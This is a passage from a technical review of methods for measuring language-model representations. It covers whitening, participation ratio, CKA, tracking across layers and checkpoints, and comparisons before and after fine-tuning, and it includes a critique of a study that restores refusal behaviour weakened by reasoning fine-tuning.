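Harvey and colleagues describe a version of partial whitening that replaces C with (1 − α)C + αI in the whitening step, where I is the identity matrix. Setting α to 0 gives CCA, setting it to 1 gives linear CKA, and values in between give measures between the two. An α of 0.5 rescales variances of 100 and 1 to 1.98 and 1. But if all the activations were ten times larger, the same α would give 2.00 and 1.98, which is almost full whitening. Scaling each representation to an average variance of 1 beforehand makes α comparable across models.

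### Choosing the covariance and the ridge

Whitening for a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version could use the covariance of either model or of both together. Suppose the variances are 100 and 1 in the base model and 100 and 4 after fine-tuning. Raw PR rises slightly, from 1.02 to 1.08. Whitening both models by the base covariance changes the variances to 1 and 1 before fine-tuning and 1 and 4 after it, so PR falls from 2 to 1.47. Both results are correct, because the second direction's variance is still small in raw units but is four times its value in the base model.

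Whitening with the base model's covariance puts several models fine-tuned from it on the same scale. But a direction with little variance in the base model gets a very large weight if fine-tuning increases its variance.

Pooling both models' activations limits that effect but can hide a shift in the mean. Suppose two groups of equal size each have a variance of 1 along some direction, and their means are 10 standard deviations apart. Pooling them around a single mean raises the variance to 26, which reduces the distance to 1.96 standard deviations. This distance stays below 2 however far apart the means are. Centring each model separately before pooling avoids the problem.

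When there are no more inputs than dimensions, some eigenvalues of C are zero, so C has no inverse. The usual solution is a ridge, a small number r added to every eigenvalue. The size of r can determine the result. Suppose two unit vectors have 99% of their squared length along a shared direction of variance 1. The other 1% lies along a direction in which the sample has no variance, and their components there have opposite signs. Their raw cosine is 0.98.

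| Ridge | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.001 | −0.82 |

The sign flips because the unsampled direction gets a weight of 1/r. The whitened cosine approaches the raw cosine when the ridge is very large, and the cosine between the parts of the two vectors outside the sampled directions when it is very small. Any report of a whitened cosine should therefore include a plot over several ridge sizes, each stated relative to the average variance.

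Removing the outlier coordinates is simpler and doesn't amplify noise, but it works only if the strong directions lie along single coordinates. Otherwise, the researcher has to remove the leading principal components. Both methods require choosing a cutoff, and the discarded directions may matter to the model. Reporting PR with and without those directions (1.23 and 100 in the first example) is more informative than reporting either value alone.

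### A safety direction whitened with 600 prompts

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on these choices. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematical, coding and general reasoning. Afterward, the smaller model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the larger fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%. The effect didn't appear in a 14-billion-parameter version, in two models from other families or with a different mathematics dataset.

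To explain it, Zhu and colleagues extracted two directions at each layer of the base model. The safety direction is the mean difference in activations between refusals and compliant answers to the same 520 harmful prompts. The reasoning direction is the mean difference between correct and incorrect solutions to problems from four benchmarks. The correct solutions were reference texts, while the model wrote the incorrect ones, so this direction may partly encode who wrote the solution.

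They then computed the whitened cosine between the two directions, using a separate covariance matrix for each layer. They estimated each matrix from the base model's activations on 600 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, with a ridge of 0.001.

| Layer (3B) | Whitened cosine | Layer (7B) | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.471 | 0 | +0.264 |
| 5 | +0.079 | 5 | −0.019 |
| 10 | −0.013 | 10 | −0.101 |
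| 20 | −0.092 | 15 | −0.072 |
| 26 | −0.164 | 19 | −0.205 |
| 30 | −0.231 | 26 | −0.747 |
| 35 | −0.034 | 27 | −0.708 |

The cosine is negative from layer 10 onward in the smaller model and from layer 4 onward in the larger. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a small but systematic tradeoff in which improving reasoning moves activations away from refusal. They give a typical magnitude of 0.13, which fits the layers they later targeted but is too low for the last layers of the larger model. The long run of negative cosines is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the residual stream carries much of the same content from one layer to the next.

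The more serious problem is that there are too few prompts. The activations have 2,048 coordinates in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger, but 600 centred prompts span at most 599 dimensions. This leaves at least 1,449 directions in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger with no sampled variance, and the ridge alone sets their weight at 1,000. If 1% of a vector's squared length lay in those directions and the rest lay along directions of variance 1, that 1% would become 91% of the squared length after whitening.

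The true share outside the sampled directions is probably larger than 1%. For a random vector, it would be 71% in the smaller model and 83% in the larger. The covariance also comes from prompts alone, while the safety and reasoning directions come from the ends of completed answers. The reported values could be close to ordinary cosines between the unsampled parts of the two directions. If so, whitening has not corrected for anisotropy in those parts.

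The negative sign could still be real. A cosine of −0.13 is about five times the typical magnitude for two random vectors in 1,449 dimensions, although anisotropy among the unsampled directions would make such values more common. Estimating the covariance from several thousand completed answers and trying a range of ridge sizes would be a much stronger test.

The proposed remedy, the Safety-Direction Penalty, doesn't depend on the whitened cosines. It adds the squared movement along the safety direction, averaged over chosen layers, to the training loss. Zhu and colleagues used linear CKA to choose layers where fine-tuning had changed activations more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. In the larger model, penalising layers 15 to 19 reduced the rate of harmful answers from 25.3% to 11.3%. In the smaller one, penalising layers 20 to 26 failed, but extending the penalty to layers 19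 to 32 brought the rate from 20.3% back to 10.0%. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions ended 2 to 4 percentage points below that of the base models.

These results are good evidence that restricting movement along the safety direction helps in these two models. They don't test whether better reasoning causes the movement, because the penalty would oppose the movement whatever its cause.

### Word associations before and after whitening

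Ono and colleagues had far more data for each dimension, estimating each covariance from up to 100,000 samples for seven models with widths of 100 to 768. They whitened the vectors used in the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures, for example, whether the names of flowers have higher cosine similarity to pleasant words than the names of insects do.

After whitening, 12 of the 70 combinations of model and test lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, the effect size for associating musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones went from −0.87 to 1.05. People show this association very reliably, so the whitened result is more believable. The tests of racial bias, which account for 8 of the 12 losses of significance, have no comparable check.

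Word-similarity benchmarks give some independent support. GPT-2's rank correlation with human judgements on WordSim-353, a set of word pairs, rose from 0.263 to 0.620. But on a sentence-similarity benchmark, BERT's score fell from 0.633 to 0.578, and the score of a version of BERT trained to spread its embeddings out fell from 0.840 to 0.786.

Whitening also includes centring, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement in GPT-2 came from equalising the variances. Subtracting the mean may explain much of the improvement, since the average cosine was 0.997 before whitening. A comparison with centring alone would separate the two effects. The average cosine was also a poor predictor of how many results changed. RoBERTa, at 0.954, had one change in ten tests, while word2vec, at 0.059, had three.

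The ridge was again 0.001, and Ono and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other values. They recommend publishing whitened scores alongside the raw ones.

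## Following a model across layers and through pretraining

A single PR or overlap value describes one layer at one point in training. Repeating the measurement across layers and checkpoints shows when a representation changed and how fast, as long as the measurement is done the same way each time.

### A protocol for layers and checkpoints

1. Choose a set of texts and token positions, and run every checkpoint on exactly those.
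2. Fix the estimator and k, rather than setting k by a variance threshold.
3. Record the residual stream after every layer at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time.
4. Compute PR for each layer and checkpoint, and the overlap of each checkpoint with the previous one, the first and the last.
5. Repeat the measurements on untrained models from several random seeds.

Doubling the step number between checkpoints covers the first 262,144 steps with 20 checkpoints and captures early changes that a checkpoint every thousand steps would miss. However, half of those steps fall between the last two checkpoints, so it helps to add some evenly spaced ones there. Comparing overlaps also requires accounting for the interval between checkpoints, because an overlap of 0.9 between steps 100 and 200 means much faster change per step than the same overlap between steps 100,000 and 200,000.

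Comparing each checkpoint with the previous, first, or last one reveals different changes. Suppose a layer's leading direction keeps turning the same way in one plane, by 10° between consecutive checkpoints. Its overlap with the previous checkpoint is always 0.97, which looks stable, but its overlap with the first checkpoint falls to 0 after nine intervals. If the direction alternated between two positions 10° apart instead, its overlap with the previous checkpoint would still be 0.97, but its overlap with the first would never fall below 0.97. If it made three 90° jumps, each to a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, comparison with the first checkpoint would reveal only the first jump, and comparison with the last checkpoint only the third. The second jump would appear only in the comparison with the previous checkpoint.

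Comparing each checkpoint's subspace with the last checkpoint's shows when the final subspace formed. The overlap tends to rise towards the end even if the directions are only drifting, because less training separates later checkpoints from the last one. A rise well before the end is better evidence that the subspace has settled.

The untrained models serve as a baseline because random weights already give activations some structure. Similar inputs produce similar activations even without training, so a low PR or a high overlap between two categories of input may not result from training. McCann found that a model's coordinates can rotate during training, so a fall in overlap between checkpoints needs a second check with a fitted rotation or ENSD.

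### Turning from one layer to the next

The choice of reference layer also affects whether PR appears to rise or fall. Five of Oskin's nine training runs produced a usable 12-layer model. In these models, PR dropped to roughly 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last. This is nearly the reverse of the Llama 3 profile, where PR peaked in the middle. The models differ greatly in size, and the Llama 3 figures came only from the last token of each sentence, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

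PR does not change when a representation rotates, so it misses the substantial rotation between layers. Oskin fitted a rotation between neighbouring layers using the activations of ordinary tokens, then applied it to a separate set of directions that represent concepts. The rotation predicted their positions in the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they hadn't moved. The concept directions turned by about 29° per layer on average.

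If each layer turned every direction in a subspace by 29°, the overlap between neighbouring layers would be at least cos² 29°, or 0.76. Across two layers the lower bound falls to cos² 58°, or 0.28, and across three it is close to zero. A researcher who compared every layer only with the first could therefore conclude that the network had replaced its directions, when each layer had mostly turned those from the layer before.

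This applies to the concept directions as a group, but the full activations behave differently. Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fitting rotation captured only 38% of the change in the residual stream. About 64% of the resulting state was new content that could not come from rotating the earlier state, and the vectors grew 1.74 times longer. Oskin concludes that the model adds its prediction to the stream in late layers rather than forming it from content already there.

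### Training on data with known factors

A change in dimension is hard to interpret when nobody knows what the network ought to represent. Shai and colleagues avoided this problem by using their five hidden processes, which take ten dimensions to track separately. Before training, explaining 95% of the variance took about 100 of their transformer's 120 dimensions. The count fell below ten early in training, then settled at 11.

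Tracking all combinations of states jointly would take 135 dimensions by the same criterion, more than this network has. A network 480 wide is a fairer test because it had room for the joint representation, and it still gave qualitatively similar results.

To find the subspace for one process, Shai and colleagues varied that process while holding the other four fixed, centred the activations, and repeated this for many settings of the other four. They then took the leading principal components of the combined data. After training, the five subspaces had 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they shared few directions.

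Counting dimensions this way is a weak test of orthogonality, though. Two lines 30° apart with equal variances have an overlap of 0.75, yet they still need two components to reach 95% of the variance. Measuring overlap directly is more convincing. Before training, overlap was substantial for every number of components. During training it fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two components of each subspace, the number the theory predicts. The researchers could have missed most of the effect if they had kept five components per process.

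These overlaps compare different processes at the same checkpoint, so they show the processes separating but not whether any one process kept the same plane from one checkpoint to the next. Testing that would require the comparisons with the previous and final checkpoints in the protocol above.

Shai and colleagues also replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell which tokens are random has to keep track of correlations between the processes, so separate representations lose useful information. The networks still compressed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. They stayed there when few tokens were random, but later expanded when more were.

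Only the noise level differed between these runs, so we can fairly say that the noise caused the later expansion. Shai and colleagues' claim that the early compression shows a preference for separate factors is less certain. A network that learned whatever reduced its error fastest might also start with the five processes and add the weaker correlations between them later.

### Predicting further ahead

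The training task can also change a representation's dimension. Ratzon and Barak trained networks to take a position on a line and a move left or right, and to output the new position. Each position had its own input neuron, so the input did not indicate which positions were neighbours. The prediction horizon was the longest move allowed.

The last hidden layer's activations showed no clear order with a short horizon. With a horizon of half the line, they lay along a curve that followed the positions, and PR was much lower. The horizon needed for 90% of this drop grew in proportion to the line's length.

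Ratzon and Barak trace the effect to two causes. First, longer moves make the best linear map from inputs to targets more concentrated. For 100 positions arranged in a circle, their formula gives this map a PR of 32 when the longest move is one step and 4 when it is ten. Second, training biases deep linear networks towards low-rank solutions, more strongly in deeper networks. But a longer horizon also adds training examples, so the experiment changes the amount of data along with the task.

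They then trained networks on two environments with separate inputs. The representations of the two environments aligned in a shared low-dimensional structure when the horizon was long, but not when it was short. The alignment score is the cosine of the smallest principal angle between the environments' subspaces, so it doesn't measure how much the subspaces share beyond a single direction.

In a test with handwritten digits, longer horizons again gave lower PR, along with better accuracy on combinations left out of training, although results varied widely between runs. All of these comparisons are between separately trained networks, so they show how the task affects the final representation but not how the representation changes during training.

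### Three phases of pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied published checkpoints of full-sized language models. These were Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion, trained on about 4 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and recorded the last layer's activation for the last token of each passage.

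They measured the decay exponent and an effective rank they call RankMe. They computed this rank from shares of variance instead of singular values, so it corresponds to the "effective rank from variances" in the earlier table, and its scores can't be compared with those from the original RankMe. Like PR, neither measure shows whether the directions changed.

The training loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank went down, up and down again:

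- **Warmup.** While the learning rate was still rising, the activations collapsed onto a few dominant directions.
- **Entropy-seeking.** Effective rank then grew two- to threefold as variance spread over more directions.
- **Compression-seeking.** Variance became concentrated in the leading directions again, which lowered effective rank and raised the decay exponent.

The pattern held in intermediate layers and with other datasets, passage lengths and numbers of passages. It isn't always limited to three phases, since the representations in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model expanded and contracted again later in training. Each model had only one training run, with its own fixed learning-rate schedule. The learning rate was falling for most of each run, so these data cannot separate an effect of longer training from an effect of smaller steps.

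### What the models learned in each phase

Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models' predictions with those of an n-gram model, which predicts the next token by looking up the longest matching sequence in the training data. For the trivia questions they used, 89% of these matches were at most five tokens long. The Pythia models' agreement with the n-gram model rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, then levelled off or declined slightly.

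Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved through both the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, rose sharply around the time that agreement with the n-gram model stopped growing. Li and colleagues infer that models learn short word patterns while expanding and longer-range dependencies while compressing. The claim about short patterns has direct support. The claim about longer-range dependencies assumes that TriviaQA tests long context, but trivia questions are usually quite short, and the late improvement could just as well come from the model having learned more facts.

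The paper reports correlations between SciQ accuracy and effective rank across checkpoints, ranging from −0.62 to −0.89 depending on the model, all with very small p-values. But SciQ accuracy rose both while effective rank was rising and while it was falling, so the sign of the correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Successive checkpoints of one run also aren't independent observations, and anything that trends over training will correlate with accuracy. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

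In one experiment, they did intervene on the activations, either removing the 50 leading principal components or keeping only those 50, and then measured SciQ accuracy again. Guessing would give 0.25.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.835 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.308 |

Li and colleagues take this as support for measures that use the whole spectrum. It is also a serious warning about PR, which depends mostly on the strongest directions, and these models could answer science questions without them. The result sits awkwardly with the paper's account of compression too. If concentrating variance in the leading directions were what improved the models, one would expect removing those directions to hurt. (It might hurt on TriviaQA, which this experiment didn't cover.)

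### A toy model of expansion and compression

To find out what could produce the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a linear network trained to sort inputs into classes, which stand in for a language model's vocabulary. The network went through all three phases only when some classes were more common than others and it had fewer feature dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold in language models. When the researchers removed either one, effective rank grew and then levelled off.

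In the toy model, common classes separate first. The representation then expands as the network becomes more confident about them. When rare classes begin to separate, no spare dimensions remain, so the network reuses existing directions, and the strongest of these grows fastest.

Part of the explanation is a growth law for the singular values of the features:

dσᵢ/dt = gᵢσᵢ

Here gᵢ measures how well the remaining prediction errors line up with direction i. Li and colleagues emphasise that growth is proportional to σᵢ, but compression requires gᵢ to be larger for the directions that are already strong. If gᵢ were the same for every direction, all the singular values would grow by the same factor, and PR and effective rank would stay constant.

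The controls show that both conditions are needed in this toy model. The mechanism may not operate in a transformer, because the analysis assumes linear features and training examples that don't interfere with one another. Training language models with a more even token distribution would test the idea directly.

### Effective rank after pretraining

Li and colleagues also followed Tülu, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, through three further stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised effective rank steadily. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it further. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, lowered it.

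For supervised fine-tuning, they suspected that the expansion reflects memorised examples and makes models less robust. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on a dialogue dataset. Later checkpoints fitted that dataset better but did worse on a different one. Their win rate against models tuned on the second dataset fell from 14% to 9%. The base model's effective rank rose over the same period, but the additional pretraining alone could explain the result.

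After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model was more likely than its DPO starting point to solve a competition mathematics problem within 16 attempts, but less likely to within 256. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model tries. It doesn't show that the lower effective rank caused the narrowing, because the same training produced both.

The Tülu results come from one model whose training stages ran in a fixed order, with activations measured on web text rather than on the training prompts. RLVR might have a different effect on a model whose representations DPO hadn't already expanded.

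### Does effective rank predict performance?

If compression or expansion made models better, the relationship should also hold across different models. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* by training 108 small models based on the OLMo design. The models had 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens, and varied in batch size, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small).

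Their main measurement is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for every vocabulary entry. This is a property of the weights, so it differs from the quantity Li and colleagues tracked. Higher effective rank generally went with lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. Effective rank also didn't reliably predict performance after fine-tuning, but models with severely collapsed matrices degraded more when the researchers stored their weights at lower precision.

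Training settings explain much of this. Larger batches consistently raised effective rank, but loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank, although the smallest models performed best with weak weight decay. Models trained on more tokens had higher effective rank and lower loss, but Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of steps constant, so those models were also trained with larger batches.

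Pythia-14M gets worse near the end of pretraining, just as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply, and other researchers had attributed the decline to that drop. To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a nearly identical OLMo-style model. Its effective rank didn't collapse, and it didn't get worse. Another version, trained with smaller batches and fewer tokens, had a much lower effective rank and still didn't get worse, so low effective rank is not enough to cause the decline.

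The study also includes last-layer activations for the last token, the same kind of data that Li and colleagues used. Their effective rank varied much less between models than that of the unembedding matrix, and it didn't explain differences in performance. This doesn't refute the three phases, which describe change within a run and appeared in much larger models. It does mean that the correlation within a run can't be used to rank finished models. (Kulkarni and colleagues' own summary of the phases has them backwards, linking low effective rank to memorisation.)

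Oskin's experiments come closer to changing dimension on purpose. In one, he added a penalty that pushed every layer's activations towards the directions the unembedding matrix reads. In two others, he pushed only the second half of the network's activations towards those directions, kept the first half's at right angles to them, and inserted a fixed rotation between the halves. One of these used a sparse rotation, which only swaps coordinates within pairs and flips some signs, and the other used a dense rotation, which mixes all the coordinates. The table gives averages over the usable runs, with PR averaged over the first seven layers. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

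| Training | Usable runs | PR | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 24 | 0.266 | 19.2 |
| Every layer pushed | 6 of 15 | 14 | 0.258 | 19.5 |
| Sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 30 | 0.260 | 19.2 |
| Dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 54 | 0.257 | 19.3 |

PR varied almost fourfold while performance barely changed. This is fairly strong evidence that PR in these layers doesn't determine how well a model of this size predicts text, although harder tasks might depend on the lost dimensions. The result applies only above some minimum PR, because Oskin excluded runs whose activations had collapsed to a few directions. In one run from a related experiment, PR fell to about 2 in the first four layers, and perplexity rose to 33.

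## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reduce the number of directions a network uses, replace those directions, or do both. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running the base and fine-tuned models on the same inputs, then comparing their PRs and measuring the overlap between their subspaces.

| PR | Overlap | Simplest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | High | Selection: the network keeps some old directions and weakens the rest |
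| Falls | Low | New directions, fewer than before |
| Steady | Low | Rotation: a similar spread of variance on different directions |
| Steady | High | No change that these measures detect |

Whether an overlap counts as high or low depends on the split-half ceiling, the chance level, and how many directions the researcher takes from each model. Suppose a base model spreads its variance equally over 40 directions in a layer 1,000 wide, and fine-tuning keeps only ten of them. PR falls from 40 to 10, and the ten-dimensional subspace lies entirely inside the 40-dimensional one, so the overlap is 1 (chance is 0.04). But if the researcher took ten directions from each model, the base model's ten would be an arbitrary choice among 40 equal ones. The expected overlap would then be 0.25, and fine-tuning would seem to have replaced most of the directions when it had only selected among them. If PR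 rises, it helps to check whether the old subspace lies inside the new one.

When PR is steady and overlap is low, ENSD stays high if the same patterns across inputs have only moved onto new directions, and drops if new patterns have replaced them. When PR and overlap are both steady, the mean, the overall scale or the weak directions may still have changed, and so may the model's behaviour.

### Controls for a fine-tuning study

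Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed shows how much of the change is reproducible. Suppose the first run turns the leading direction until its squared cosine with the original is 0.8. If the second run turns it the same way, the squared cosine between the two fine-tuned directions is 1. If the second run turns it equally far but in an unrelated way, the squared cosine is 0.64. A result near 0.64 would mean that the data determined how far the direction turned but not which way.

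The second control trains the base model for the same number of steps on its pretraining data, because any further training changes the activations somewhat. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) includes runs close to this control. Billa fine-tuned language models on Wikipedia sentences, sometimes with a new objective and sometimes with the pretraining objective. He measured the change with Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains between two activation matrices after they are centred, scaled to the same size and rotated into the best alignment. It runs from 0 for identical representations to √2 (about 1.41) for unrelated ones.

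| Final-layer distance | Pretraining objective | Filling in spans | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.330 | 0.301 | 0.657 |
| OPT-125m | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.278 | 0.313 | 0.571 |

SimCSE trains a model to give two versions of the same sentence similar vectors and different sentences dissimilar ones. It clearly changed the final layer more than the control did. Filling in missing spans of text did not, at least in BERT and OPT, so a paper that reported a distance of 0.278 for that task without the control could easily mistake the effect of more training for the effect of the task. (Wikipedia is narrower than the text OPT and Pythia first learned from, so some of the control's own change may come from the data.)

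A researcher should also compare the models on text both related and unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on mathematics, for example, might reorganise the activations for mathematical text and leave those for ordinary text unchanged. Zhu and colleagues made a similar comparison when they looked for layers that had changed more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Both models should read the same text, because if each generates its own answers, their activations will differ partly because the answers differ. Comparing correct attempts with incorrect ones, as Jha and colleagues did, has the same problem.

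### Selection among pretrained features

Selection, the first outcome in the table, has the best developed theory. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derive when it should happen in a diagonal linear network, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs and has a separate hidden unit for each input. Each input's coefficient is the product of a first-layer weight and an output weight (strictly, the difference between two such products, so that it can be negative). The inputs act as candidate features, and each task uses only some of them.

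After pretraining, Anguita and colleagues keep the first-layer weights and reset all the output weights to a chosen size γ. Many sets of coefficients would then fit a small fine-tuning dataset perfectly. They prove that training picks the set with the lowest total penalty, where a coefficient z on one input contributes

q(z) = (√k/4) × (1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) arcsinh(2z/√k))

and k depends on that input's pretrained coefficient β:

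√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ²

Here c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. The relative scale λ runs from −1, when the output weights are much larger than the first-layer weights, to 1, when the output weights are much smaller.

A larger k means a smaller penalty on a coefficient. With c = 0.001 and λ and γ both 0, √k is about 2 for an input with a pretrained coefficient of 1, and 0.004 for an input that pretraining didn't use. A coefficient of 1 in fine-tuning then has a penalty of 0.23 for the first input and 2.95 for the second. Fine-tuning therefore favors features learned in pretraining unless the data require new ones.

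Anguita and colleagues describe the penalty with two exponents. The first, the ℓ-order, measures how fast the penalty grows with the new coefficient. A value of 1 favours a few large coefficients, and a value of 2 favours many small ones. The second, pretraining dependence, is −1 if the penalty is inversely proportional to the size of the pretrained coefficient and 0 if the penalty does not depend on pretraining. "Rich" learning changes the features, while "lazy" learning mostly recombines fixed ones.

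| Regime | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence | Result of fine-tuning | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent | 1 | 0 | A few features, old or new | λ near −1, γ near 0 |
| Lazy, dependent | 2 | −1 | Old features, hardly refined | c near 0, λ near 1 |
| Lazy, independent | 2 | 0 | Small weights on many features | c or γ very large |
| Rich, dependent | Below 2 | Below 0 | A few of the old features | Intermediate λ, small c and γ |

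The two exponents always add up to at least 1, so no network can have both an ℓ-order of 1 and a pretraining dependence of −1. The fourth regime is a compromise, and whether it helps depends on the task. In one comparison, where pretraining used 10% of the inputs, a lower λ raised the error when fine-tuning needed all of these inputs. It reduced the error when fine-tuning needed only a tenth of them, because favouring a few features was then worth some loss of dependence on pretraining. The error formulas come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but simulations of the same networks agreed with them.

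#### The test on CIFAR-100

To test the theory on a realistic network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 98 of the 100 classes of images in CIFAR-100. They then fine-tuned it on the remaining two classes, and repeated this for 50 random choices of classes. In separate experiments, they changed the initial scale of the early layers, the initial scale of the whole network, and the scale of the final classification layer after pretraining.

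Smaller early layers improved accuracy on the two new classes, although the order of the individual settings was not always consistent. A larger overall scale reduced accuracy. A smaller classification layer helped with an intermediate number of fine-tuning examples.

In the rich, dependent regime, PR should fall during fine-tuning, and ENSD between the old and new representations should be close to the new PR. The second condition means that nearly every dimension left after fine-tuning existed before it. Anguita and colleagues report this pattern for all three changes of scale, and also when they shrank all the weights between pretraining and fine-tuning, a method from earlier work. They found the pattern stronger for some changes than for others, and they claim it only for the network's final layer.

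The signature has an implication for linear CKA. ENSD is linear CKA times the geometric mean of the two PRs, so if ENSD equals the new PR, then

CKA = √(PR after / PR before)

If pure selection reduced PR from 20 to 5, linear CKA would be 0.5. Someone who looked only at linear CKA might think that fine-tuning had replaced half of the representation, even though it had added nothing new.

However, a dominant direction can produce the same pattern as selection. Take the earlier example, with one direction of variance 900 and a hundred of variance 1, and suppose fine-tuning raised the large variance to 2,000 and replaced all the weak directions. PR would fall from 1.23 to 1.10, and ENSD would be 1.17, close to the new PR. This matters for two-class tasks because one direction is enough to separate the classes, and training is likely to strengthen it. Repeating the analysis without the leading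 component would test this explanation.

Anguita and colleagues caution that their theory covers a two-layer diagonal network, whereas a ResNet is nonlinear and has residual connections and batch normalisation. They also didn't control how many features the two-class tasks needed or how many of those the network already had. They ran further experiments with house-number images, another optimiser, a 60/40 split of the classes and small transformers doing modular arithmetic, but reported only how well the networks generalised. Smaller early layers generally helped there too, but generalisation results alone don't test the signature.

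Batch normalisation also makes the scale experiments harder to interpret. It rescales each channel's output, so shrinking the weights of the preceding convolution barely changes the network's output. But halving those weights doubles their gradients, so under plain gradient descent the first step is four times as large relative to the weights. Some of the benefit of smaller early layers may therefore come from faster learning in those layers.

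### Does change concentrate near the output?

During fine-tuning, the layers near the output may change more than early layers simply because they take larger steps. This matters for practitioners who freeze early layers to save computation, since they rely on the common belief that fine-tuning mostly changes the late layers.

Billa measured the Procrustes distance between representations before and after fine-tuning in 240 runs on 15 models, including transformers, a recurrent network and a state-space model, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. He took measurements at seven depths and fitted a straight line to them, with a positive slope meaning that change increases towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 main runs with ordinary training methods. On BERT-base, replacing the 290 mathematical and relational test inputs with Wikipedia sentences changed the slopes by up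 to about 30% but did not change the ranking of the five training objectives by slope.

He then removed the difference in step size. After every update, he rescaled the change in each layer, without altering its direction, so that its norm was exactly 0.001 of the norm of that layer's weights. The table gives the slope under ordinary training, then with equal steps. Barlow Twins, like SimCSE, trains sentence vectors directly instead of predicting words.

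| Model | Pretraining objective | Filling in spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125m | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

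With equal steps, the slope remained clearly positive in 12 of the 20 cases, was close to zero in three, and turned negative in five. Larger steps near the output therefore can't explain the whole pattern, but they seem to explain most of it in some models.

In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, the feed-forward block takes the attention block's output as input. In Pythia and CodeGen, the two blocks take the same input and run in parallel. Billa suggests that the first design produces more specialised layers, but he treats this difference as specific to small models because the order of the slopes reversed in larger ones. When he continued the pretraining objective with equal steps, the slope was 0.10 for OPT-1.3B and 0.27 for Pythia-1.4B.

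The full depth profiles also show that equal steps often produced far more total change than ordinary training, although they were meant to produce about the same amount. When Pythia-160m continued its pretraining objective, the distance at 40% depth was 0.09 under ordinary training. With equal steps, it was 0.96 at that depth and 0.48 at the final layer, a large hump in the middle of the network that can't be seen from the slope of zero. With SimCSE, equal steps moved every measured layer of GPT-2 by at least 0.97 out of a possible 1.41. When every layer has changed that much, the slope is of little use for locating the change.

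Billa attributes the SimCSE results to early layers whose gradients are almost zero. Equal steps scale these gradients up to match those of the other layers, so the early layers mostly follow noise. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the control can add change as well as remove a bias. Billa ran each equal-step experiment with one seed. Across three seeds of ordinary training, the slope for Pythia with SimCSE had a standard deviation of 0.14, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

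#### How much change belongs to the final layer

Measured by linear CKA, the change in two of these models is even more concentrated in the final layer. That layer accounts for 98% of all the change in GPT-2 and essentially 100% in OPT, compared with 41% in BERT-base and 47% in Pythia. Billa concludes that architecture determines how many layers take part in fine-tuning.

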